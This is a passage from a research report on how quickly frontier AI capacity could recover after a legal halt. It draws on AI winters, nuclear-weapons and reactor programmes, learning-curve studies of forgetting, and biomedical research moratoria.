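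Cloud companies that borrow to buy chips would be in the second company's position. If rental income fell below their loan payments, lenders could force a sale even when the holding value in the formula was higher than the market price. A richer company could buy the chips cheaply and hold them, so a forced sale would reduce latent capacity only if the chips were scrapped, moved to unrelated work or sent to a country outside the halt.

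Governments could have the opposite effect by paying for the upkeep of stored chips, either to keep them for military or scientific use or to stop them from going abroad. In the earlier example, this would make a stored chip worth 18 instead of −7 when *p* is 0.1, so the owner would have no reason to scrap it. Subsidies for new fabs would also give companies less reason to wait, since they would risk less of their own money. If a government paid 30% of a $100 project, the value needed to justify it at 20% volatility would fall from $186 to $130.

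## Where AI researchers went when funding collapsed

Unlike idle chips, which their owners can store, researchers have to find other work when their projects end. Many AI researchers had to do so in two periods known as AI winters. The first followed cuts in British and American government funding in the 1970s, and the second began around 1987, when the young AI industry collapsed.

### The Lighthill report and the cuts of the 1970s

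In 1971 Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. He came from outside the field and spent about two months reading and talking to researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) approved of advanced automation, such as machines that read printed text, and of computer models of the brain. He was much more doubtful about building robots that imitated human abilities, which researchers had defended as a bridge between automation and brain modelling.

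Lighthill's doubts mattered most at Edinburgh, the leading British center, where Donald Michie's group was building a robot that assembled toy models from a heap of parts. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) used Lighthill's papers to show that his review was less independent than it appeared, because the council had steered him before he started.

*A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) reports that Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff by 1979. It gives no matching figure for the years before the review, so the size of the fall is unclear. Lighthill denied doing any harm, writing in 1982 that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" because it allowed the university to sideline Michie. He was defending himself, but Edinburgh researchers did produce important work in those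 years, including a compiler that helped spread the programming language Prolog.

In the United States, most AI funding had come from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (now DARPA), and had gone to a few laboratories, especially at MIT and Stanford. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding research without a direct military purpose. Legislators were worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War, so the American cuts would probably have come even without the Lighthill report.

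### Did the field shrink?

Alan Bundy, who joined Edinburgh in 1971, recalls in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the Lighthill report led to drastic cuts in AI funding around the world. This is the usual account, but the historian Thomas Haigh rejects it in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM.

Haigh found that the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew about 23% a year during the supposed AI winter, compared with 19% a year before it. By 1978, one in eleven ACM members belonged to the group. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books throughout the 1970s.

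Neither measure shows who had a job or a grant. Society membership costs little, so a researcher who had lost a contract could remain a member. Haigh accepts that the famous laboratories may have suffered. He thinks their staff shaped later accounts of the period because they gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. Meanwhile, AI was spreading to many more universities.

His evidence on the number of people interested in AI is better than the other side's recollections. It has little bearing on Britain, where the shortage of posts at Edinburgh supports the usual story. The American case suggests that a field can lose much of its largest funder's support and still gain people if they can do the work cheaply elsewhere, but frontier training is too expensive for that.

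### The collapse of expert systems

The boom of the 1980s centered on expert systems, programs that applied hundreds of rules collected from human specialists. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to turn customers' orders into lists of parts, and said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. Japan, Britain and the United States also started large public programs.

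At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the public programs failed, every start-up closed and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. Much of this came true, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM). DARPA gave up its main project, a self-driving military vehicle, at the end of 1987. Companies found that programs meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its systems, and few other companies could afford that.

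Specialized AI computers failed for a different reason. Several companies sold expensive machines designed to run Lisp, the language most AI programs used, but ordinary workstations became much cheaper and improved faster because they had far more buyers. By July 1990, according to *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, the Wall Street Journal was reporting "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks" across the American AI industry.

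| Company | Main business | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lisp Machines | AI computers | Bankrupt in 1987 |
| Symbolics | AI computers | Bankrupt in 1993 |
| Carnegie Group | Expert systems | Sold to a British company in 1998 |
| Inference | Expert systems | Sold in 1999 |
| Teknowledge | Expert systems | Closed between 2007 and 2010 |
| IntelliCorp | Expert systems | Sold its assets in 2019 |

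The four best-known expert-system companies all lasted at least a decade after the slump began. IntelliCorp, for example, rewrote its software for personal computers. Some AI specialists could therefore keep related jobs for years, although these four companies probably outlived most of the others.

Conferences shrank slowly too. Clancey and Mazzetti reported in *AAAI News* that the main American AI conference still attracted 5,588 paying visitors and 96 vendors in 1988. Only 43% of the visitors came from research, education or consulting, and the rest included people from manufacturers, banks and government. Total attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in *Communications of the ACM*.

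### New employers and new job titles

Nobody seems to have tracked AI researchers as a group through either winter, so the evidence on where they went comes mostly from individual careers. Stephen Salter, who helped build Edinburgh's robot, became famous for his work on wave power. Michie moved to a separate unit in 1974 and helped found an AI institute in Glasgow in 1983. Peter Hart worked on a mobile robot in California until ARPA's money ran out, then became known for an expert system that searched for minerals. He later ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger before starting his own company.

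Some researchers left AI because they had lost faith in its methods. Terry Winograd had written SHRDLU, a program that discussed toy blocks in English, but he later said he had carefully scripted its famous dialogue. He turned to software design and the way people use computers, and more funding would probably not have kept him in AI.

Many others did similar work under a different name. Rule-based programs came to be called "business logic" in the 1990s, and companies also used them to protect networks. Some of this work moved into the database industry, where companies such as Oracle added rule processing to their products. University researchers working on neural networks or statistical methods usually called their field machine learning or pattern recognition.

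Established professors mostly kept their posts. Haigh has seen no evidence that they moved to other subjects in large numbers or that universities dropped their AI courses. The ACM's 1991 model curriculum included AI and robotics as one of ten subjects that every computer science student should study. But grants became harder to win, which left fewer openings for doctoral students and postdocs. The second winter therefore probably reduced recruitment more than it drove out experienced people.

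While AI funding collapsed in some countries, South Korea's AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. If only some countries halted AI development, programs elsewhere could likewise keep growing, and researchers would have a strong reason to move to them.

### IBM's speech researchers and Renaissance Technologies

IBM began studying speech recognition in the 1970s. Its group, under Fred Jelinek, used large amounts of text to calculate which words were likely to follow one another, rather than trying to program the rules of grammar. By 1984 their system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The group later applied similar methods to translation.

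In 1993 two of the group's leaders, Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, joined Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund that used statistics to predict prices. The brothers Stephen and Vincent Della Pietra followed. The four had written the most influential early paper on statistical translation, and none returned to language research. Brown and Mercer eventually ran the fund together.

This is weak evidence about the effect of the AI winter, because IBM did not class the work as AI and was losing billions of dollars and cutting jobs for other reasons. It is better evidence that finance can use the same skills, pay more for them and keep people permanently.

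Other researchers carried on the translation work. In 1999 a summer workshop team at Johns Hopkins University rebuilt the IBM software from the published papers and released it free. Franz Och, a doctoral student on the team, later led machine translation at Google. The team could rebuild the software quickly because the IBM group had published its mathematics in detail. Frontier developers publish much less about their training methods, so outsiders would find it harder to replace a team that left during a halt.

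People and chips can also move from finance to AI. Liang Wenfeng, who ran the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, founded the AI developer DeepSeek in 2023. The fund had already bought thousands of Nvidia chips for its trading research. Hedge funds could keep skilled people and chips in use during a pause, and some of each might return to AI afterward.

### Who rebuilt the field

Britain reversed its policy about ten years after the Lighthill report. In 1983 the government responded to an ambitious Japanese computing project with the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million including industry's contribution. A 1982 review had already recommended strengthening Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who co-wrote the review, had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973.

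Williams and colleagues found that the Alvey programme allowed Edinburgh's AI department to expand rapidly. The department had only four academic staff in 1979, so most of the growth must have come from newcomers. The four who had stayed still mattered because they could teach them. Edinburgh had also kept training doctoral students, including Geoffrey Hinton, who completed a thesis on computer vision there in 1977.

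Hinton worked on neural networks, which most AI researchers had abandoned. He found more interest among psychologists in California than in Britain. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a paper on back-propagation, a method for adjusting the connections in a network with several layers. He moved to Toronto soon after, partly because he objected to the American military's role in computer science.

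The revival of the 1980s was small. Yann LeCun, a former postdoc of Hinton's, went to AT&T, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. At its Bell Labs, he and others built networks that read handwritten digits, and banks used the technology to process checks from 1996. For more than a decade afterward, few researchers worked on neural networks. From 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which supports groups of scientists in several countries, funded a small program on them led by Hinton. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal were members.

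Progress was fast once computers were powerful enough. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students needed only months at Microsoft to match a speech system the company had worked on for more than ten years. In 2012 he and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network trained on graphics cards. Hinton was 64 and had never left the field. Most people who joined the boom that followed were new to neural networks.

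The deep learning breakthrough of 2012 is the closest the AI winters came to an overhang. Gamers had paid for better graphics chips and the internet had supplied millions of labeled images, while a few researchers kept improving methods that could use them. But nobody had forbidden larger networks, so the breakthrough did not follow the lifting of a restriction. It also depended on new techniques, not just better hardware. The history supports the narrower claim that a small group can preserve an idea for decades and others can then take it up quickly.

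Hinton's group could keep researching neural networks because small experiments were cheap and legal. If a pause banned only the largest training runs, university researchers could do the same, but they could not practice managing a run on tens of thousands of chips. A cap on all capabilities research would also restrict many of the smaller experiments.

### The frontier workforce

Few people can train a frontier model. OpenAI credited roughly 280 people in its 2023 report on GPT-4, and DeepSeek listed about 200 authors on its V3 paper. The companies employ many more people in sales, products and operations. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees in 2025.

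They are also very well paid. The Wall Street Journal calculated that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. That summer Meta offered a few researchers packages reportedly worth more than $100 million each. At least two of the people it hired from OpenAI went back within about a month.

Many employees leave AI companies even without a pause. The investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that about 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after being hired, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Many of those who left went to rivals, so counting every departure as a loss to the field would overstate the losses.

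Experienced researchers can form a new team quickly. Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven others, most of them from established AI laboratories, and about two years later its Grok 3 model was competitive with the best models on many tests. A team that reassembled after a pause might be just as quick if its members had stayed in related work, though some of their skill would have faded. It would also need chips and data, which xAI could buy freely.

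Related jobs would be plentiful in a halt limited to capabilities research. Companies would still need engineers to run models cheaply across thousands of chips, which requires much of the same knowledge as training. Other researchers could work on safety, products for customers, chip design or robotics. A halt that also covered deployment would remove many of these jobs, and researchers would be more likely to move to finance or ordinary software companies.

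High pay could keep people in AI or help them leave. Employees who expect their shares to gain value after a halt have a reason to stay, but they lose that reason if the shares collapse. Some employees are already rich enough to retire. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion worth of shares.

### What a legal halt would change

Funders and students doubted that AI worked during the AI winters, but during a pause they would know that it did, and could expect high pay and plentiful investment as soon as the law changed. Researchers would have a stronger reason to stay close to the field than Lisp programmers had in 1990, and companies would have a stronger reason to keep employing them. Recovery should therefore be much faster than the quarter of a century that AI conferences needed.

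But a ban would be harder to avoid than unpopularity. Researchers survived the second AI winter partly by renaming their work, which would not exempt a training run from the cap that Larsen and Dean propose. Some researchers might also accept the reasons for the halt and decide not to return.

The LessWrong commenter doubted that a pause of less than five years would deter newcomers. The conference figures give that view some support, since the field took more than a decade to reach its lowest point. Doctoral training also takes about five years, so a student who started at the beginning of a three-year halt would graduate after it ended.

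But students can react sooner than the commenter assumed. After the dot-com crash, the number starting computer science degrees at American universities with doctoral programs fell from about 16,000 in 2000 to about 8,000 in 2007, according to the Computing Research Association. Few of these students can have doubted that computers worked, but they saw fewer jobs and news reports that companies were moving programming abroad. Yet the number of computer science doctorates awarded each year roughly doubled between 2002 and 2007, perhaps because a weak job market makes graduate school more attractive. Universities can only admit more graduate students if they have the money, which many AI groups lacked in the second winter.

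Established researchers, as well as students, can move into frontier AI. Senator found one paper with large language models in its title at the main American AI conference in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Two years is too short to train a researcher from scratch, so most of the authors must have switched from neighboring subjects. After a halt, many could switch again if machine learning outside the frontier remained healthy.

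Even if everyone returned, the workforce would be smaller than it would have been without a halt. Suppose a group of developers has 1,000 frontier researchers and adds 30% a year. Without a halt, it would have about 2,200 after three years. If it hires nobody during a three-year halt and 30% of its researchers leave for good, it would have 700. Of the missing 1,500, 300 left and about 1,200 were never hired.

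The developers could fill many of those jobs from neighboring fields, but the newcomers would need time to learn. AI systems, which already help build their successors, might do some of the work. The commenter's guess is therefore reasonable for a halt of two or three years with an expected end, especially if inference and university research continue. It is much less convincing for a halt with no end date, because students and employers would start making other plans long before five years had passed.

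## Skills lost between nuclear projects

A team that reassembles after a long halt may no longer be able to do everything it once could. The nuclear industry is a good place to study this because governments and companies stopped making several complicated things for decades, then tried to start again, and auditors recorded much of what happened.

### Knowledge that documents leave out

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* describes the distinction that the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie draw between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and so store in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so people pass it on mainly by working together.

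In 1995 the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Dozens of current and retired laboratory staff told them in interviews that computer simulations simplified the physics, and that designers needed judgment to know when to trust a result. Newcomers gained that judgment by working beside experienced colleagues for years. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation, the weapons would be partly "uninvented". People could still build them again, but the work would be more like inventing than copying.

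Eugene Wigner expected the atomic bomb's design to be so simple that he advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, according to an article in The Independent. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had not expected to be hard. Even with detailed information from spies, the Soviet Union took four years after the war to test its first bomb.

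The Soviet delay is weak evidence that tacit knowledge matters, because the country also had to produce plutonium. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis writes that besides tacit knowledge, a new nuclear power needs processing plants, money and institutions able to run a huge construction project. A shortage of any of these could have delayed the Soviet program by years.

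An American experiment in the 1960s is a more direct objection. The Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design one from unclassified sources, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. Within about three years they had a design that Livermore's experts considered credible. But nobody built it, and the experts had supplied results for the experiments the group proposed. The project therefore shows that capable newcomers can recover a design on paper, but it provides little evidence about whether they could manufacture it.

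Other technologies also suggest that permanent loss is rare. *Technically Lost* (criticalmaas) reports the writer Étienne Fortier-Dubois's argument that few technologies have ever disappeared without someone recovering or matching them. Relearning can still be slow. Christopher Ford, a former American arms-control official, wrote that in weapons design "it can be terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence" (quoted in *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, Foreign Policy In Focus). *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons program, alongside the loss of its materials and institutions. For an AI halt, the practical question is how much time and money relearning would take.

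### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s and then stopped. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a program to refurbish the W76 and needed more of the material. The agency had to build a new plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, because the old one had been demolished in the 1990s, Herald Scotland reported.

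In March 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the program and found that NNSA no longer knew how to make Fogbank. NNSA had "kept few records of the process", and almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left, according to the passage quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts*.

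Engineers had a tentative process for making Fogbank by March 2007, but the material had problems in its final tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. That September, when the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA made Fogbank one of its highest priorities. It completed the warhead in September 2008, a year late, after spending $69 million on the production problems.

Los Alamos later explained part of the difficulty. The finished material depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and modern cleaning methods had removed it. The workers of the 1980s had not known the impurity mattered, so even perfect records of what they thought they were doing, or interviews with all of them, would not have revealed it.

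Arms-control groups disputed that the delay proved a loss of expertise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that GAO's report showed terrible management instead. The Arms Control Association blamed an unrealistic timetable, disagreements over safety procedures and poor oversight. GAO's findings partly support both sides. NNSA had lost the knowledge, but it had also recognized the risk and written a plan to reduce it, which it failed to carry out effectively. Better management might have avoided much of the delay even though the experts had gone.

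The whole recovery, including the new plant, took most of the time between 2000 and 2008. The $69 million cost of relearning looks modest for a product that nobody had made in nearly two decades, but it covers only the production problems.

### Plutonium cores after Rocky Flats

The United States had a longer gap in making plutonium cores, which every American warhead contains. During the Cold War the Rocky Flats plant near Denver made more than 1,000 a year. The FBI raided it in June 1989 over suspected environmental crimes, and production stopped later that year. With the Cold War over, the government needed few new cores and never restarted the plant.

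Los Alamos, which had continued to work with plutonium on a small scale, took over making the cores in the 1990s. It delivered its first core for the stockpile in 2007, 18 years after Rocky Flats stopped, and made about 30 over the next few years. In 2013 the laboratory's director halted most work in its plutonium building because of safety concerns. Many of the specialists who prevent accidental chain reactions had resigned, and the shortage of a dozen or so experts was enough to stop a facility with hundreds of other employees. Some operations stayed shut for about three years.

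Congress later required NNSA to be able to make at least 80 cores a year by 2030, and the agency planned to split the work between Los Alamos and a new plant in South Carolina. Government auditors reported in January 2023 that NNSA had no complete schedule or cost estimate for the work. They identified at least $18 billion to $24 billion in potential costs, and NNSA had already acknowledged that it would miss the 2030 date. Los Alamos finished the first core intended for a new warhead in October 2024.

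Lost skill explains only a small part of the 35-year gap. For much of that time, officials and scientists disagreed about whether the country needed new cores, since the old ones last for decades. Congress refused to pay for a large replacement plant in the 2000s, and the government shelved another planned building in 2012. Modern safety rules also made plutonium buildings slower and more expensive to build. The case is therefore better evidence of what happens when a factory closes and no customer insists on a new one than of how skills decay. It is more like a chip maker cancelling a fab than an AI developer stopping training.

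### Practice without testing

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Its laboratories then had to maintain weapons they could no longer test and train replacements for designers who would soon retire.

The Stockpile Stewardship Program, which costs billions of dollars a year, gave weapons scientists work other than nuclear testing. They compare supercomputer simulations with records of past tests, take apart old warheads to check for aging, and run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory that cost about $3.5 billion, lets them study matter under extreme conditions. Los Alamos also recorded interviews with retiring designers and created a multi-year course in which newcomers studied earlier weapons and tests.

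This gave designers little experience producing anything new. In the 2000s two teams competed to design a replacement warhead, partly for practice, but Congress ended the funding before anyone built it. In 2015 Congress set up a program specifically to exercise the skills needed for every stage from design to production.

The laboratory directors still certify existing weapons each year without fully testing them. This is good evidence that people can maintain a complicated technology for decades under a ban on its most important experiment. It is weaker evidence that they could still create a very different design, because the laboratories haven't fully tested one since 1992.

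A cap on the largest AI training runs would create a similar situation. Developers could train smaller models and study records of earlier runs, and would get results from small experiments much faster than weapons designers do. But the government paid for stewardship because it wanted to keep the weapons. An AI company would have to pay for practice itself, and would recover the money only if the work also improved a product it could sell.

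### Reactors after a long building gap

Reactor construction is a broader test because it involves welders, suppliers, inspectors and managers as well as designers. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026), a study of the Olympic Games, argues that organizers learn less when projects are far apart, because organizational memory and team cohesion fade. Knowledge can be lost especially quickly when one team hands a project to another.

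The last reactors that Finland and the United States had completed were started in the 1970s, and France had last started one in 1991. All three then chose large new designs. South Korea had kept building reactors, and its companies also won a contract for four at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates.

| Project | Construction began | Planned opening | Actual opening | Planned cost | Approximate final cost |
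|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 2005 | 2009 | 2023 | €3 billion | €11 billion |
| Flamanville 3, France | 2007 | 2012 | 2024 | €3.3 billion | €13.2 billion |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | 2013 | 2016 and 2017 | 2023 and 2024 | $14 billion | $35 billion |
| Barakah 1 to 4, built by South Korea | 2012 to 2015 | 2017 to 2020 | 2021 to 2024 | $20 billion | $24 billion to $32 billion |

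The costs are not strictly comparable. For example, Flamanville's €13.2 billion is in 2015 prices and excludes interest, while Vogtle's total includes it. But the three projects that followed a long gap all cost at least two and a half times as much as planned, while Barakah cost at most 60% more than planned.

South Korea started building twelve domestic reactors of one basic type between 1989 and 2008 and finished most in about five years. A 2016 study by Jessica Lovering and colleagues found that the country's construction costs had fallen over time, unlike those of most other countries. Critics replied that the figures came from the state-owned utility and that nobody had independently audited them.

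Korean builders had more trouble with their next design. Shin Kori 3, begun in 2008, took eight years instead of five, partly because suppliers had forged safety certificates for cables that workers then had to replace. Shin Hanul 1 took more than ten years. Building reactors steadily therefore did not guarantee finishing them on time, and some of the program's earlier speed may have come from lax checks.

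China's experience helps distinguish delays caused by lost skill from those caused by a new design. China was building reactors continuously when it ordered the same designs as France and the United States. Taishan 1, the same type as Flamanville 3, took about nine years to build, and Sanmen 1, the same type as the Vogtle reactors, took about nine and a half. Both were roughly four years late, even though the workforce had recent experience.

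Vogtle 3 took only about a year longer than China's Sanmen 1, so lost construction skill probably doesn't explain most of Vogtle's delay. The companies started building before the design was complete, factories delivered large sections late or with defects, and regulators had required changes to protect the reactor against aircraft crashes. Westinghouse, the reactor's designer, went bankrupt in 2017. But some of the Chinese project's delay came from faulty coolant pumps made in the United States, so inexperienced suppliers may have slowed that project too.

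Flamanville took eight years longer than Taishan, and there is direct evidence of lost skills. Jean-Martin Folz, a former car executive who reviewed the project in 2019, reported a general loss of skills in the French nuclear industry, especially in welding. Faulty welds in the main steam pipes delayed the reactor by about three years. Folz also blamed weak project management and an initial estimate that had never been realistic. In Finland, the regulator found in 2006 that several subcontractors had no experience of nuclear work and did not understand its quality standards.

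An AI developer that resumed after three years might likewise be using a new generation of chips and a new type of data center while training a larger model than anyone had trained before. Delays caused by these changes could be mistaken for lost skills, even if everyone on the old team had returned.

### Measured rates of forgetting

Economists have tried to measure this loss in industries that make the same product many times, where workers usually need fewer hours for each unit as they gain experience. If experience lasts, having built an airplane ten years ago should reduce a company's hours per plane as much as having built one last month, so a larger effect from recent production is a sign of forgetting. The Financial Times' *How economies forget* explains that researchers can therefore estimate forgetting even while productivity is rising.

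Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* studies the Lockheed L-1011, a passenger jet. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, at rates from 4 to 42 a year. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours of direct labor, about a sixth as many as the first. After that the hours rose again, which ordinary learning could not explain.

In his model, *E* is the company's stock of experience, *q* is the number of planes it completes in a month and *δ* is the share of experience that survives each month. The labor needed for a plane is *L*:

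*E*(next month) = *δE* + *q*

*L* = *AE*^(−0.63)

*A* is a constant. The exponent means that doubling experience reduces labor by about 35%. Benkard estimated *δ* at 0.96, so 61% of experience survives a year (0.96¹² = 0.61). If Lockheed had stopped production for a year, the equations imply that the next plane would have needed 36% more labor. After three years, 23% of the experience would have remained and the next plane would have needed two and a half times as much labor.

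The company also lost experience when it changed the product. Benkard estimated that only about 70% of the skills carried over to a shorter version of the same plane, so the first shorter plane needed about 25% more labor than the standard version would have.

Estimates for the Liberty ships, American cargo vessels of the Second World War, vary much more. In 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated that a shipyard would retain only 3.2% of its knowledge after a year, according to Bongers's *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry* (2017). The physicist César Hidalgo summarises their results as a loss of 15% to 25% a month, as quoted by the blogger kingcnut in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*.

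In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Peter Thompson (2007) returned to the original records in the National Archives and allowed for differences between the ships each yard was building. He found much slower forgetting, at a rate that "may well be zero". The Financial Times gives his estimate as 3% to 6% a month, or roughly 40% to 50% a year, though the monthly rates compound to 31% to 52% a year.

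| Work studied | Experience lost per month | Experience lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime ships, Argote, Beckman and Epple | 15% to 25% | 86% to 97% |
| Wartime ships, Peter Thompson | 3% to 6%, possibly zero | 31% to 52%, possibly zero |
| L-1011 aircraft, Benkard | 4% | 39% |

The estimates differ partly because productivity can change for several reasons. In an earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson showed that productivity at one large yard also rose because of new equipment and less careful building, which left some ships more likely to crack. A researcher who credits all the improvement to learning may also mistake later changes in equipment or quality for forgetting.

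The same dispute affects the aircraft figure. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes a study in which Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski compared production costs before and after strikes at Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. When they added strikes and parts shortages to a model of production, they found a much smaller role for forgetting. Benkard had tested for the effect of a strike, but not for parts shortages. Kleiner and his colleagues had no direct data on Lockheed's shortages either and used a substitute, so their result for its L-1011 is less certain than the one for McDonnell Douglas. Managers also stayed at work during the strikes, which would preserve more knowledge than a halt in which whole teams left.

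How quickly skills decay also depends on the kind of work. Lockheed's workers rarely repeated some tasks, and union rules let senior employees move into other people's jobs whenever the workforce grew or shrank, so one vacancy could affect as many as ten positions. By contrast, *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* found "virtually no depreciation of knowledge" over seven years at an architectural engineering firm.

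Individuals also lose skills they don't practice. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study, paid volunteers learned to assemble and take apart a mechanical device, and returned up to 114 days later. The amount they had learned and the time they had been away accounted for 71% of the variation in how much they forgot. In *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, Brachet and David (2011) separated the effect of individual forgetting from that of staff turnover at ambulance companies, and found that individual forgetting was substantial. Keeping an AI team on the payroll without practice would therefore preserve only part of its skill.

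### What AI developers would retain

Training an AI model leaves far better records than building a ship. A company can keep the exact code, settings and data, along with logs of every step. It can also save the model at many points during training and restart from any of them years later. Nobody could save a half-made batch of Fogbank and copy it perfectly. Records can also outlast the company, as Qimonda's memory-chip documents did.

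Engineers have already built much of the practical skill of running large systems into software. In 2021 and 2022 Meta trained a language model called OPT-175B on 992 accelerators, and its engineers had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures. Its later Llama 3 run used more than sixteen times as many accelerators and had over 400 interruptions of all kinds, but only three needed significant manual work, and software handled the rest. Meta could keep that software through a pause, even if the engineers who wrote it left.

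AI systems now write much of the code at the leading companies, which should help preserve know-how. When an engineer asks an AI agent to fix a training program, the request, the changes and the test results are usually recorded. After a halt, a new employee could ask an agent to search those records and explain why the old team made a particular choice. The agent might also diagnose faults that once required an experienced engineer.

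But an agent can only recover knowledge that somebody recorded or that it can work out again by experiment. An agent searching the records would miss something like Fogbank's impurity, because the people who made the material had not noticed that it mattered. *Fading Memories* (Gerlach and Lange, 2026) adds that machine-learning systems bring new risks to an organization's knowledge, because their predictions depend on historical data. Older, rule-based software stores knowledge more stably. An agent trained on the problems of 2026 might give poor advice about chips designed three years later, and engineers who had relied on agents for years might have too little practice to notice.

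Experience probably matters most at the largest scale. Some faults appear only when tens of thousands of chips work together for weeks, and a training run can go wrong gradually without stopping. Engineers then have to decide whether to continue, change the settings or return to an earlier saved version, and a wrong decision could waste millions of dollars. Small experiments give little practice at this. Running models for customers keeps engineers familiar with the chips and networks, but the work is usually divided among many separate groups of chips, so one failure does much less damage.

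No one has measured how quickly companies lose experience in frontier training. Suppose good records and related work limited the loss to 10% a year, and the labor needed depended on experience as it did at Lockheed. After a three-year pause, 73% of the experience would remain, and the first new run would need about 22% more labor than if the company had never stopped. At Benkard's rate of 39% a year, it would need about 150% more.

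The lower rate seems more plausible for a halt that left small-scale training and inference legal, and the loss of skill in writing code or preparing data could be close to zero. If a halt banned all capabilities research and companies dismissed their training teams, the higher rate would be more plausible for the largest runs. Even then, a returning team could practice on a run a tenth of the final size. That would take weeks or months, whereas a reactor builder may need a decade to learn from one project before starting the next.

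## Scientists and funding under biomedical moratoria

A training team can regain lost skill quickly after a pause only if enough of its members have stayed. Biomedical moratoria are a better guide to whether they would stay than market slumps are. Agreements, regulators and funders have several times stopped biologists from doing promising experiments they still wanted to do, whereas a company that loses its customers in a slump has little reason to continue.

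| Case | What stopped | Length | What could continue | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Two kinds of experiment, by voluntary agreement | 7 months | Other gene splicing | Scientists resumed under rules that loosened over several years |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | Making the H5N1 virus spread more easily between mammals, by voluntary agreement | 12 months | Vaccines, drugs and tracking of natural strains | The leading laboratories planned new experiments within months |
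| US virus funding, 2014–17 | New federal money for certain experiments on three kinds of virus | 38 months | Exempted projects and most other virus research | Eleven projects waited until the end |
| US stem-cell funding, 2001–09 | Federal money for work on new embryonic cell lines | 7½ years | Older lines, and any work with private or state money | American research fell behind, then largely caught up |
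| Gene therapy after 1999 | One university's trials, and later some others | No fixed length | Laboratory research and most trials elsewhere | The field shrank and returned with safer methods |

None of these measures stopped a whole field, and a binding AI halt would be stricter. Regulators could legally forbid a gene-therapy trial whoever paid for it, but the other four cases relied on voluntary agreement or control of federal money.

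### Gene splicing after the moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA, and have bacteria copy it. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or genes from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year. About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with safety rules.

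Gene splicing grew very quickly in the late 1970s, but this does not show that an overhang was being released. The basic technique dated only from 1973, so the field would have grown quickly anyway. There is also no good yearly count of experiments that would reveal a jump in 1975.

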